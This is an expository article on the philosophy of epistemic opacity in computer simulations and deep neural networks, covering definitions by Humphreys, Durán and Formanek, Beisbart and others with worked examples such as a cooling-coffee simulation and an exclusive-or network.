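# The opacity of computer simulations and deep neural networks

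## Simulations, neural networks and programs whose every step is open

In the philosophy of science, opacity is the difficulty people have in knowing or understanding how a process gets from its input to its output. The debate about it mainly concerns two kinds of computer program. A computer simulation calculates how a model of something, such as the atmosphere or a galaxy, changes over time. A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using a great many numbers set during training. Both consist of explicit instructions, and a person who has the code can read any single instruction and carry it out with pencil and paper. But the people who build these programs often cannot explain why they produced a particular result. Philosophers ask what these people lack, given that they can inspect every step.

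### How a simulation runs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), scientists first used computer simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics, just after the Second World War. In the narrow sense of the term, a simulation is a program that works out the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The program applies a rule to the model's present state to calculate its state a moment later, then applies the same rule to the new state. Lenhard's *Thought Experiments and Simulation Experiments* (2016) uses this automated repetition to distinguish simulations from thought experiments, which rely on intuition.

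Suppose, for example, that a cup of coffee at 90 degrees is in a room at 20, and that in the model it cools at a rate per minute of one tenth of the temperature difference between them. The difference is 70 degrees, so a simulation with one-minute steps subtracts 7 and gets 83. The difference is then 63, so the simulation subtracts 6.3 and gets 76.7 degrees after two minutes. But the model's equation describes continuous cooling, and its exact solution at two minutes is about 77.3. The simulation's result is too low because it holds the rate of cooling fixed within each minute. Steps of half a minute give 77.0, and steps of a quarter of a minute give 77.2.

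Replacing a continuous equation with finite steps (discretisation) is unnecessary for coffee, whose equation has an exact solution. Many equations in science have no exact solution that anyone can write down, so scientists have only the stepped approximation. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, uses examples from HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, to distinguish a program's output, outcome and result. The output is a number, say 0.44. The outcome is what that number means in the model, namely that the global average sea level rises by 0.44 metres over some period. The result is what scientists then conclude about the actual sea. A scientist can understand what the number means without knowing why the model's sea rises by that amount.

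### How a neural network runs

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, give the rectified linear unit as the default function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers before the last are called "hidden" because the training data specify what the network should output but not what these layers should contain. A network with several hidden layers is called deep.

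The nonlinear function is simple but necessary. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without the nonlinear function a hundred layers could do no more than one. The standard illustration is "exclusive or", a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. No single weighted sum can compute it, because as the second input goes from 0 to 1, the output must rise if the first input is 0 and fall if the first input is 1, while a weighted sum gives the second input the same weight in both cases. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 every time.

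Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. In Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's example network, all four weights into the hidden units are 1. Hidden unit A has a bias of 0, and hidden unit B has a bias of −1. Each adds its bias to the sum of the two inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit has a weight of 1 on A, a weight of −2 on B, and a bias of 0.

| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output: A − 2B |
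|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (from −1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who can add can fill in this table, and doing so proves that the network is right, since the table covers every possible input. The reader can also see why the network works. Unit A counts the ones, and unit B is above zero only when both inputs are on. The output subtracts twice the value of unit B from the count, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and reduces 2 to 0.

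A person who has seen this can answer questions that the table does not cover. If the output weight on unit B were −1, the count of 2 would come down to 1, and the network would compute ordinary "or". To handle three inputs and answer 1 whenever the number of ones is odd, the network would need a third hidden unit, because the present scheme would turn a count of 3 into 3 − 4 = −1. The new unit must be above zero only when all three inputs are on, and the output must add it twice. Somebody who could only execute the steps would have to run each altered network to find out what it does. Philosophers often treat the ability to infer what would change if the conditions changed as the mark of understanding why something happens.

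### Training and the network it leaves behind

People chose the nine numbers in this example by hand, but ordinarily a separate program finds such numbers. It starts from small random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the answers. It then calculates the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The list of these rates is the gradient, and the program uses it to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the new weights are θ − εg, where θ is the old weights, g is the gradient and ε is the step size.

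To work through one such step, suppose that the output weight on unit B is −1.5 instead of −2 and the other weights are unchanged. For the input 1, 1, the network then outputs 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but the correct output is 0. With the squared error as the loss, the gradient for this weight is twice the error times the value of unit B, or 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to −1.6 and the output to 0.4. The next step moves the weight to −1.68, and each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error.

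A real training program adjusts all the weights at once. It obtains the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the loss back towards the input. It usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. The philosophers Boge and Grünke note in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* that training may take tens of thousands of passes through the data. A low training loss does not guarantee that the network will do well on new inputs, so its builders also test it on examples not used in training.

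Training is also not guaranteed to find tidy weights, or the best ones. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) recalled Minsky and Papert's complaint that a simple rule is guaranteed to solve problems that can be solved without hidden units, but no equally powerful rule exists for networks that have them. The weights that gradient descent reaches depend on the weights it starts from. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville remark that for exclusive-or it would usually not find clean whole numbers like those above.

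For example, it might instead find weights of 0.4 into unit A and 1.6 into unit B, hidden biases of 0 and −1.6, and output weights of 2.5 and −1.25. This network gives the same four answers for the same reason, since only the scale of each hidden unit has changed. It still counts, though a reader who saw only these numbers would have to work to discover that. A different network gives the same answers without counting. One of its hidden units subtracts the second input from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, each replaces a negative difference with zero, and the output adds the two results. Correct answers on every possible input therefore do not settle which explanation is right. To find out, one has to look inside the network or remove a unit and see which answers become wrong. Without unit B, the counting network is wrong on 1, 1, whereas the subtracting network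 is wrong on one of the mixed inputs if either of its units is removed.

The training procedure is thus distinct from the trained network. The procedure is a program that people wrote, often a short one. It produces the network, which is a list of numbers with a simple recipe for applying them to an input. An engineer may know every line of the training code and still not know what a given weight contributes to a given answer. Someone could also work out what the finished weights do without learning how training arrived at them.

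### Algorithmic transparency

Written rules fix every step of the coffee simulation, the training program and the trained network, including how to get from each step to the next. Anyone with access to the code can inspect and execute these rules. Boge and Grünke, following Lenhard's *Epistemologie der Iteration. Gedankenexperimente und Simulationsexperimente* (2011), call this property algorithmic transparency.

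The condition about access matters because a company can keep its code or its weights secret from outsiders, but that is a different sort of obstacle, which publication would remove. Even Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to calculate some quantity, normally take those numbers from a generator that follows a rule and repeats its sequence when given the same starting value. However, the same algorithm can produce different results when programmers write it in another language or translate it into machine instructions with another compiler. The rules that fix every step are then those of a particular implementation on a particular machine, and there are far more of them than the scientist's own code contains.

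Some authors use "algorithmic transparency" differently, to mean knowledge of the learning method or of a high-level algorithm, which describes what the program does in terms a person can reason with. "Unit A counts the ones" belongs to such a description, unlike the nine numbers and the instruction to multiply and add. In Lenhard's sense, a trained network is algorithmically transparent even if nobody has a high-level description of it. Lenhard saw no conflict between open rules and an obscure process. His article contrasts thought experiments, which work only if they are transparent to the thinker, with simulation experiments, which are opaque because the model's behaviour is complex.

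### When execution and understanding part

Anyone who works through the four rows of the exclusive-or network will mostly understand why they come out as they do. But even before electronic computers, people carried out calculations without understanding them. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser recalls Charles Babbage's 1832 account of the mathematical tables that Prony organised during the French Revolution. Many human computers each did a small part of the arithmetic without understanding, or needing to understand, the whole calculation. A leading mathematician who did understand it oversaw the process and could in principle check each step.

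A single person can be in the same position with a very small program. The economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971 puts squares of two colours on a chessboard and gives each square a preference about how many of its neighbours share its colour. One can state the rules in a minute and apply them by hand. Schelling found that even mild preferences led, after several rounds, to fully segregated boards, which is not obvious from the rule for one square. Thinking briefly about how one move affects the neighbours explains much of this result. Larger systems are harder to explain in this way. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) open *Neural Networks* with Alan Turing's 1948 remark that machines of this character can behave in very complicated ways when they have many units, and present-day networks may have billions of weights. Everyone may then be in the position of Prony's computers, with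 each step in order but nobody having an overview. The dispute about opacity is about what such an overview consists of, and whether an observer who could run through all the steps would thereby have it.

Paul Humphreys made the opacity of simulations a topic in the philosophy of science with his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004). He called the path from the initial to the final state of many simulations "epistemically opaque" because most of its steps are not open to direct inspection. *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, credits him with coining the term that year. Beisbart, however, traces Humphreys's treatment back to work from 1994 and lists other writers, including Sherry Turkle, who had noticed the opacity of simulations before the book appeared.

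### Checking a program without following it

Scientists have developed their own ways to check programs that are too long to follow, which they divide into verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly. The code must carry out the intended algorithm, and the algorithm must come close enough to the true solution. In the coffee example, typing 0.01 instead of 0.1 would violate the first requirement. The sequence 76.7, 77.0, 77.2 is evidence on the second, since the answers settle down as the steps shrink. Scientists can apply this test even without an exact solution to compare with. Validation means checking whether the model fits the part of the world it is meant to describe well enough for the purpose at hand. For the coffee, this requires a thermometer and a real cup. Beisbart points out that some simulations need no validation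 because they explore an imaginary world, such as one with a modified law of gravity.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has objected that the two tasks are not so separate, because modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel the errors of discretisation. In the coffee example, suppose that a real cup is at 77.3 degrees after two minutes, and that a modeller keeps the one-minute steps but lowers the cooling rate from 0.1 to 0.095. The simulation now gives 77.3 as well. The exact solution of the altered equation is 77.9, so the program matches the cup only because of its discretisation error, and smaller steps would make the match worse. The match depends on the combination of equation and step size, and is no evidence that either is right on its own.

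Both kinds of checking can give people reason to trust a result without explaining why it came out. Whether they still lack anything important depends partly on conceptual arguments and on proofs about what an observer with unlimited computing power could find out. Case studies of large codes in physics and climate science provide evidence about what scientists manage to learn about their own programs. Experimenters have also analyzed systems whose every state they had recorded, to see whether complete data yield an explanation, and have measured how well people follow models whose workings are fully visible. A system's record of reliability in tests is relevant to whether its users need an explanation at all.

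## Definitions of opacity and the thought experiments that test them

Philosophers have defined opacity as not knowing a program's steps, as being unable to check them, or as not understanding why they lead to its result. These definitions mostly give the same answer for large simulations, but different answers for very simple programs and for people who know and check every step.

### Knowing the relevant elements

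*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gave the definition that most later authors start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (those relevant to knowledge) at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A long proof that is opaque to a student may become clear to her months later, so its opacity to her is not essential. But Humphreys holds that most computations in science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

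This was part of an argument about whether simulations matter to philosophy. Frigg and Reiss (2008) had claimed in *The philosophy of simulation* that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, and that most of the problems they do raise are variants of old ones. Humphreys replied that philosophers had always treated science as something humans carry out, but that humans now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He called this problem the anthropocentric predicament. The mathematician who oversaw Prony's human computers did not have this problem, but once scientists began using electronic computers, parts of the route from theory to application became inaccessible to everyone.

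Authors disagree about how essential opacity is related to the ordinary sort. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats it as a special case, in which the person will not know all the relevant elements at any later time either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a different kind of opacity, since it comes from the agent's nature rather than from circumstances and affects every agent with that nature. Both descriptions fit the definition. Whatever is essentially opaque to a person is also opaque to her at each moment, but study or better records can remove ordinary opacity, whereas only a different sort of mind could remove the essential sort. (Fundamental opacity, which would affect every agent whatever its powers, is a further notion.)

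Beisbart objects that the definition leaves two of its terms unclear. Knowing an element might mean knowing that it exists, what it does in the computation, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. It is also unclear which elements are relevant. Humphreys says that this depends on the kind of process, and that one mathematician may think a step important to a proof while another finds it too trivial to include. But if relevance depends on a person's interests, then a program is not opaque to someone who takes no interest in its details.

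Beisbart turns this into a dilemma by arguing that neither of two ways of dividing a simulation yields elements that are both relevant and unknowable. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large elements, such as the calculation of the model's state at the end of each decade, the elements are plainly relevant, but a scientist can know their results from the output. If we divide it into single additions and multiplications, nobody can know all of them, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. People use thermometers without knowing what each molecule in them does, and Humphreys himself remarked in his 2004 book that leaving out details can increase understanding.

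How serious this is depends on what the person wants to find out. A single addition can be relevant if she wants to know whether the outcome is correct, because one wrong sum early in a run may spoil everything after it. But very few single additions are relevant to why the sea rises in the model, and a complete list of the additions might make the answer harder to find.

Humphreys quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Humphreys uses the example to argue that scientists often need new, large-scale descriptions to make sense of what a simulation does. But a person who had memorised the tape would know every molecular step and still lack those descriptions. The definition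 could cover this case if those descriptions counted as "relevant elements", but then opacity would no longer be mainly a matter of too many steps.

### Surveying a justification

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, keep Humphreys's definition and try to make it precise. They treat a simulation as an argument. Its premises are the model's assumptions and initial conditions, its inferences are the computations, and its conclusion is the outcome. The relevant elements in Humphreys's definition are then the steps of this argument. A simulation is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps. She may lack access because the computer generates and discards the steps too quickly, or because her memory is too small. Even with every step in front of her, she may be unable to check them all against the rules.

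Their example of a transparent process is a program that displays "hello world". If you write it in machine code and know the processor's basic circuits, including the half-adder, which adds two binary digits, you can justify every step of its execution. You don't have to work through the half-adder each time, because you already know how it works and may treat its result as justified. The size of a step therefore depends on what the person already knows. The only difference with longer programs is that the full justification would take too long to give.

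Durán and Formanek take the idea of surveying from a debate about the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. This map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list, but each arrangement on the list is "reducible", which means that the smallest map cannot contain it.

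A country with only three neighbours is the simplest example of reducibility. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains such a country. If we shrink the country to a point, the resulting map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. When we put the country back, its neighbours have at most three colours between them, which leaves a fourth for the country, so the original map did not need a fifth. The proof has more than a thousand arrangements, most of them much more complicated than this one. Appel and Haken acknowledge that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

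The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made it a new kind of proof. He called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and he held that surveyability is part of what makes proofs convincing. Paul Teller replied a year later, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, that we need surveyability to verify that a proof is correct, but that an unsurveyable proof is still a proof. Teller also thought that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements with the help of a computer. Beisbart notes that one could take the same view of simulations. If checking by machine counts as surveying, then a scientist who checks her simulation with another program has surveyed it, and it is no longer opaque to her on Durán and Formanek's definition.

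Mathematicians have since taken checking by machine much further. A formal proof spells out every inference so exactly that a program can check it. In 2000 Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, began by formally proving that part of the code in a later version of the four-colour proof was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. To settle this, he set out to formalise the whole proof of the theorem. A separate program can check such a proof, and people can test that program on many other inputs. This is about as strong a reason as anyone could want for believing the theorem. But knowing that the program accepted the proof does very little to explain why four colours are enough.

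Simulations involve far too many calculations to check by hand. HadCM3, a British climate model, belongs to a class of models that simulate centuries in steps of half an hour. A run of 400 years has about seven million steps. Someone who checked one step every minute, day and night, would need more than 13 years, and each step contains far more arithmetic than anyone could check in a minute.

Durán and Formanek point out that it is not logically impossible for a human being to survey such a run, since the idea of a person checking seven million steps involves no contradiction. Calling it metaphysically impossible would require an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and calling it physically impossible would require specifying a physical theory. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which something is impossible if people cannot do it with finite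 time, space and mental capacity. This reading correctly counts climate models as essentially opaque, but it makes essential opacity less exact than it sounded, because no sharp line separates a run that a determined team could check in thirty years from one that it could not.

Julian Newman denies that simulations have to be opaque. In his view, the modellers are to blame when they are, since well-designed software consists of modules in which people can find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good design also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide lower-level details from those who work at a higher level, so that people can use a module without knowing how the machine carries it out. Both claims are plausible, since a modular program is easier to repair partly because nobody has to think about all of it at once.

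Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek's definition escapes his dilemma. On their definition, knowing a step means checking that it is correct, and nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however we divide it up. But he objects that this is the familiar problem of verification under a new name. Scientists know that they cannot verify a simulation by hand, so they test programs on problems with known solutions. Durán and Formanek also argue that a simulation's reliability can justify trust in its results, a view they call computational reliabilism.

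A definition can describe a familiar problem and still be correct. Beisbart's more damaging criticism is that the definition singles out one cause of opacity and leaves out the rest. For example, Cyrille Imbert has pointed out that experts from different fields often build a simulation together, and that expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole. This obstacle would remain even if the program were short.

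The definition also leaves out programs that are simple but still hard to understand, such as Schelling's segregation model and John Conway's game of life. In the game of life, each square of a grid is either alive or dead. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Beisbart mentions the game as a case in which the states and rules are easy to grasp but the outcomes are not. One starting pattern of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. A patient person could check all these steps with pencil and paper, so the run is surveyable, but she would probably still have no idea why it took 1,103 steps and not 200.

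### Susan, who has checked everything

Beisbart makes the same point with a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked that they are correct. The simulation is not opaque to her on either Humphreys's definition or Durán and Formanek's, but Beisbart argues that she may still lack two things.

Susan may not see how the computations are connected. In his example, a variable v is above 1 at some step because it was above 0.8 one step earlier and two other variables were each above 0.1. Suppose the program adds these three numbers to get the next value of v, and they were 0.85, 0.12 and 0.11. Susan knows the numbers and knows that 1.08 is their correct sum, but she may still not have noticed that any three numbers above those thresholds would have put v above 1, which is the general fact that explains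 the result.

She may also be unable to say what would have happened if something had been different. In the coffee simulation, Susan has checked the two subtractions that take the coffee from 90 degrees to 76.7. To find the result for a room at 10 degrees instead of 20, she has to start again, subtracting 8 and then 7.2 to get 74.8. Another person, who has noticed that the gap between the coffee and the room shrinks by a tenth every minute, can multiply the new gap of 80 by 0.9 twice to get 64.8, then add the room's 10 degrees. This saves little work for two minutes, but for an hour Susan needs sixty steps for each new question, while the other person can see at once that the gap will almost have vanished.

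Checking each of the millions of steps behind an outcome does not tell Susan which early values affected it. She arguably does see the connections within a single step, since she has to apply the rule to the earlier values to check the later one. The other half of the thought experiment depends on what else Susan can do. If she is fast enough to check a whole climate simulation, she is presumably fast enough to calculate a different one from the beginning. Beisbart says only that her checking does not by itself give her this ability, and he leaves open whether someone who could recalculate everything in an instant would still be missing something.

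### Understanding why

Beisbart concludes from cases like Susan's that opacity is resistance to both knowledge and understanding. On his definition, a use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. He has in mind scientists who have built the simulation, know its model and variables, and have just run it for the first time. A method as a whole is as opaque as its typical uses. A simulation of a special case with an exact solution might be easy to understand, but that would not make simulation in general less opaque.

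Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills for an account of understanding. In her view, a person who understands why something is so grasps the relation between the fact and its explanation. This grasp shows in six abilities, each of which the coffee simulation can illustrate.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow an explanation that someone else gives | Follow the account of the gap that shrinks by a tenth every minute |
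| Explain the fact in one's own words | Give that account to another person |
| Infer the fact from the explanation | Start with a gap of 70 degrees and arrive at 76.7 after two minutes |
| Infer a different fact from a changed explanation | Start with a room at 10 degrees and arrive at 74.8 |
| Give the explanation when told the fact | Explain why the coffee is at 76.7 degrees |
| Give a changed explanation when told a different fact | Say what would have left the coffee at 74.8 degrees |

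The last question has more than one answer, since faster cooling in a room at 20 degrees could also have left the coffee at 74.8 degrees. According to Beisbart, anyone who knows why an outcome arose can easily acquire the abilities that concern only the actual outcome. The two that concern changed conditions are much harder to acquire, and these are the ones scientists lack.

Beisbart's main example is HadCM3's projection that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. He distinguishes three levels at which someone could explain why the model gave this figure. A hardware-level explanation starts from the computer's initial physical state and uses the laws of electric circuits to derive its final state. A computation-level explanation starts from the numbers in the program and follows the algorithm to derive the final numbers, assuming that the hardware works properly. Both explanations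 then need a translation from the machine's final state into a statement about the model's sea. A model-level explanation starts from the model's climate in 1990 and applies the laws that hold in the model, in which the ocean and the atmosphere affect each other once per simulated day. It assumes that the program solves the model's equations accurately enough.

No human could know the explanation in terms of hardware or the one in terms of computations, because both contain too much detail. But Beisbart thinks that scientists can know the explanation at the level of the model without too much difficulty. They chose the initial state and the equations, verification gives them reason to think that the program solves the equations, and they can read from the output that a rise of 0.44 metres follows. So they know why the model's sea rises by that amount.

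This explanation gives the scientists only limited knowledge, because it lists everything that could have affected the result without identifying what did. If the model had given 0.32 metres, they could have offered the same explanation with a different number. The abilities that concern changed conditions require more. The scientists would have to say how far the sea would rise if the model treated clouds differently, and what change to the clouds or to the initial state would have led to 0.32 metres. They cannot read the answers off the equations, which have no exact solution, or trace them through the machine, because there are too many computations to follow and the hardware is too complicated.

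Whether simulations are opaque therefore depends largely on whether understanding requires these further abilities. Some philosophers hold that understanding why something is so involves no abilities beyond those involved in knowing a correct explanation of it, and Beisbart acknowledges that the question is not settled. If they are right, his own argument makes simulations look rather transparent, since he grants that scientists can know an explanation of the outcome at the level of the model. To resist that conclusion, he would have to say that this explanation is not good enough.

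### Running the program again

An obvious reply is that scientists who want to know what would happen if the model treated clouds differently can change the code for clouds and run the program again. Climate scientists routinely start a model from slightly different states, change its parameters and compare different versions of it. If this counts as inferring what would happen under changed conditions, they have the ability that Beisbart says they lack.

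Beisbart answers that such runs take a lot of processor time. He cites a 2011 report that a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about 4 hours to simulate one month on one core of a Cell processor. At that rate, a run of 400 years, or 4,800 months, takes 19,200 hours, which is 800 days. The period from 1990 to 2100 takes 220 days. A scientist who wanted to try ten different treatments of clouds over the 400 years would need nearly 22 years. These totals are rough, because newer processors are faster and scientists can use many at once, but the full-resolution model needs more computation. If a scientist cannot get the processor time, Beisbart says, she cannot make the inference in practice. If she can get it, she still has to wait, and on his definition a simulation is opaque if its outcome is difficult to understand, even if not impossible.

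According to another version of the objection, scientists who watch many runs and look at pictures of the results might learn to predict what a change will do without running the program. Beisbart agrees that this training helps, but he sees three limits. It takes many runs. Scientists usually learn something qualitative, for example that raising a certain parameter will bring more rain, when they often need to know how much more. And they learn about changes within the model, not about what would happen if the hardware failed or if someone had programmed the method differently.

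The argument that a process is opaque because its result takes a long time to compute is weaker than it looks. A laptop can run 1,103 steps of the Game of Life almost instantly, but a person who has seen the result a hundred times may be as puzzled by it as before. If opacity came mainly from having to wait for the result, faster computers would remove it even if nobody understood the process any better.

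Beisbart has better evidence in a 2007 paper he quotes by the climate scientist Matthew Collins and colleagues. They changed several parameters of their model, such as how readily substances spread through the ocean, and ran it again. The changes had little effect on global mean temperature or on how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They wrote that the next stage would be to understand why. They knew from the new runs what would happen under the changed conditions, but did not think that this answered their question.

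This example counts against the idea that running the program again gives understanding, but it also raises a problem for Beisbart's definition. If understanding is the ability to say what would happen under changed conditions, it should not matter whether a person works out the answer herself or gets it from a computer. Beisbart considers ruling out the computer's help, on the grounds that opacity is a relation between people and simulations, so the simulation should not count as part of the person. But he leaves the question open. He has already allowed scientists to use computers for verification, and some philosophers think that people and their machines now form a single knowing system. The definition seems to need a further condition, that the person can reach the answer in far fewer steps than the program takes. The person who noticed the shrinking gap in the coffee simulation meets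 this condition, but Susan does not.

Rerunning a program is also of little use when something has gone wrong, because a program that contains a mistake will repeat it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramón Alvarado argues that opacity matters most when people are trying to find out how a system fails. Beisbart likewise says that understanding an outcome can help scientists locate a bug.

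### Insight and control

Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, a draft of an article published the following year, takes a more favourable view of what scientists learn by experimenting with their models. His examples are simulations of nanoscale matter, where both the material and the simulation behave in surprising ways. By varying the calculations and viewing images of the results, researchers can get a feeling for how a model behaves and learn to control the phenomena, even though the model remains opaque to them. Lenhard regards this as a pragmatic kind of understanding, aimed at rules for designing things. It differs from traditional insight, in which a person can follow why the model behaves as it does.

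The difference between the two shows in unfamiliar cases. A person who has watched the coffee simulation many times with rooms between 15 and 25 degrees could probably give a good estimate for a room at 18 degrees, but she may have no idea what to expect in a room at 95. Someone who knows that the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's shrinks by a tenth every minute can say that the coffee will warm up. An observer who tested both people only between 15 and 25 degrees might be unable to tell them apart.

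Beisbart says that his view is compatible with Lenhard's, and it mostly is. The understanding described in *Surprised by a Nanowire* would give a person some of the abilities on Hills's list to some extent, and Beisbart accepts that understanding comes in degrees. However, Lenhard describes the result as control over a model that stays opaque, while Beisbart says that exploring a model helps researchers overcome its opacity.

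Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that pragmatic understanding requires skills rather than abilities. Skills are specific to a task, and people can learn them and have some control over when to use them. People must also be responsible for having these skills, and in science, they must deserve praise for developing them. If so, this is a reason not to credit a scientist with understanding just for having access to a fast computer. Learning which runs are worth doing would count as a skill in Stuart's sense, but starting another run hardly would.

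### Degrees of opacity

Opacity presumably comes in degrees if understanding does. San Pedro argues that this already follows from Humphreys's definition, although most authors write as if a process were either opaque or not. A person who studies a program for a year comes to know more of its relevant elements, so it is natural to say that the program has become less opaque to her. Opacity can likewise differ between two people who know different amounts about the same program, or between two programs when one person knows more about one than the other. Essential opacity then sets a lower limit. People can reduce a climate model's opacity, but their nature prevents them from reducing it to zero.

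Beisbart also thinks that opacity comes in degrees, but he measures it by the difficulty average scientists have when they first run a simulation. On his view, the method does not become less opaque when one team gets to know its own model well. San Pedro thinks that what the team learns does reduce the opacity, because a process is always opaque to someone in particular.

San Pedro's example is a pendulum. If θ is the angle of the string from the vertical, L its length, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, the equation of motion is

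d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro says that standard methods cannot solve this equation, so a computer has to approximate the motion in steps. But for small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 10 degrees, which is 0.1745 in the units used here (radians), the sine is 0.1736. If we replace sin θ with θ, the equation has a simple solution,

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. San Pedro calls this fully transparent. He concludes that experts can sometimes remove opacity altogether by turning a problem into one that they can solve exactly, and so that computer simulations are not opaque by necessity.

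One can object that the experts have stopped simulating rather than made the simulation transparent. San Pedro replies that "simulation" can refer to the whole activity of choosing, simplifying and solving a model. He adds that calculating values of the cosine differs from solving the original equation numerically mainly in the number of steps. He also considers that the expert knowledge used to justify the simplification might be opaque too, in which case the opacity would only have moved from the simulation to that knowledge. He does not claim to have settled this.

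His remark about the cosine raises a problem for his own example, because if the two calculations differ only in length, it is not clear why one of them should be fully transparent. A better reason to call the formula transparent is that it shows how the motion depends on the conditions. It shows, for example, that making the string four times as long doubles the time each swing takes, and that the size of the swing does not affect this time. In Hills's terms, the formula lets a person infer what would happen under changed conditions.

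But the formula gives these answers only for small swings. If the pendulum starts at 90 degrees, each swing takes about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives, and to understand why, a person has to go back to the original equation. That equation has an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions. Humphreys wrote that if mathematicians found new functions that solved the equations of today's simulations, the opacity of the relation between model and application would disappear. Mathematicians found such functions for the pendulum in the nineteenth century. Whether its large swings are now transparent depends on the person. Someone who knows elliptic functions well can see from the solution how the time of a swing grows with its size, while someone who can only look up their values or have a computer calculate them understands little more than before.

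## What an ideal observer could and could not know

Humphreys defined essential opacity relative to the agent's nature, so a process that is essentially opaque to humans might be clear to a being of another kind. Boge and Grünke ask whether any process would be opaque to every agent, however capable. They write Humphreys's definitions in logical notation and get stronger notions by generalising first over times and then over agents.

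### Opacity at one time, at all times and to everyone

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | A process, such as the run of a program |
| X, t | An agent and a time |
| i | A piece of information about p |
| N(X, t) = n | X has the nature n at t |
| K(X, i, t) | X knows i at t |
| R(i, X, t) | i is relevant to X at t |
| ∃, ∀ | "There is", "for every" |
| ¬, ∧, →, ↔ | "Not", "and", "if … then", "if and only if" |

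Ordinary opacity is a relation between a process, an agent and a time:

Opaque(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i (N(X, t) = n ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)).

As in Humphreys's definition, X lacks some relevant information about p at t. Boge and Grünke admit that the clause about X's nature does no work here, but they keep it because the other two definitions need it. Essential opacity generalises over times:

Essential(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i (N(X, t) = n → ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)).

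Whenever X has the nature n, X is missing something relevant. It need not be the same thing each time. Someone who can keep only 999 of a program's 1,000 steps in mind might learn every step at one time or another, but she never knows them all at once, so the program is essentially opaque to her. Fundamental opacity generalises over agents as well:

Fundamental(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i (N(X, t) = n → ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)).

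Fundamental opacity depends only on the process, so a fundamentally opaque process would be opaque to everyone at all times. Opacity that depends on the limits of particular agents is contingent, even if those agents can never overcome it.

### Problems with the formulas

Humphreys wrote about what an agent cannot know, whereas the formulas are about what she never knows. Boge and Grünke justify the change by pointing out that impossible things do not happen, but many possible things do not happen either. Suppose a woman uses a ten-line program every day and would like to know how it works, but never reads it. She lacks relevant information about it all her life, so the program is essentially opaque to her under the formula, even though ten minutes of reading would have been enough for her to understand it.

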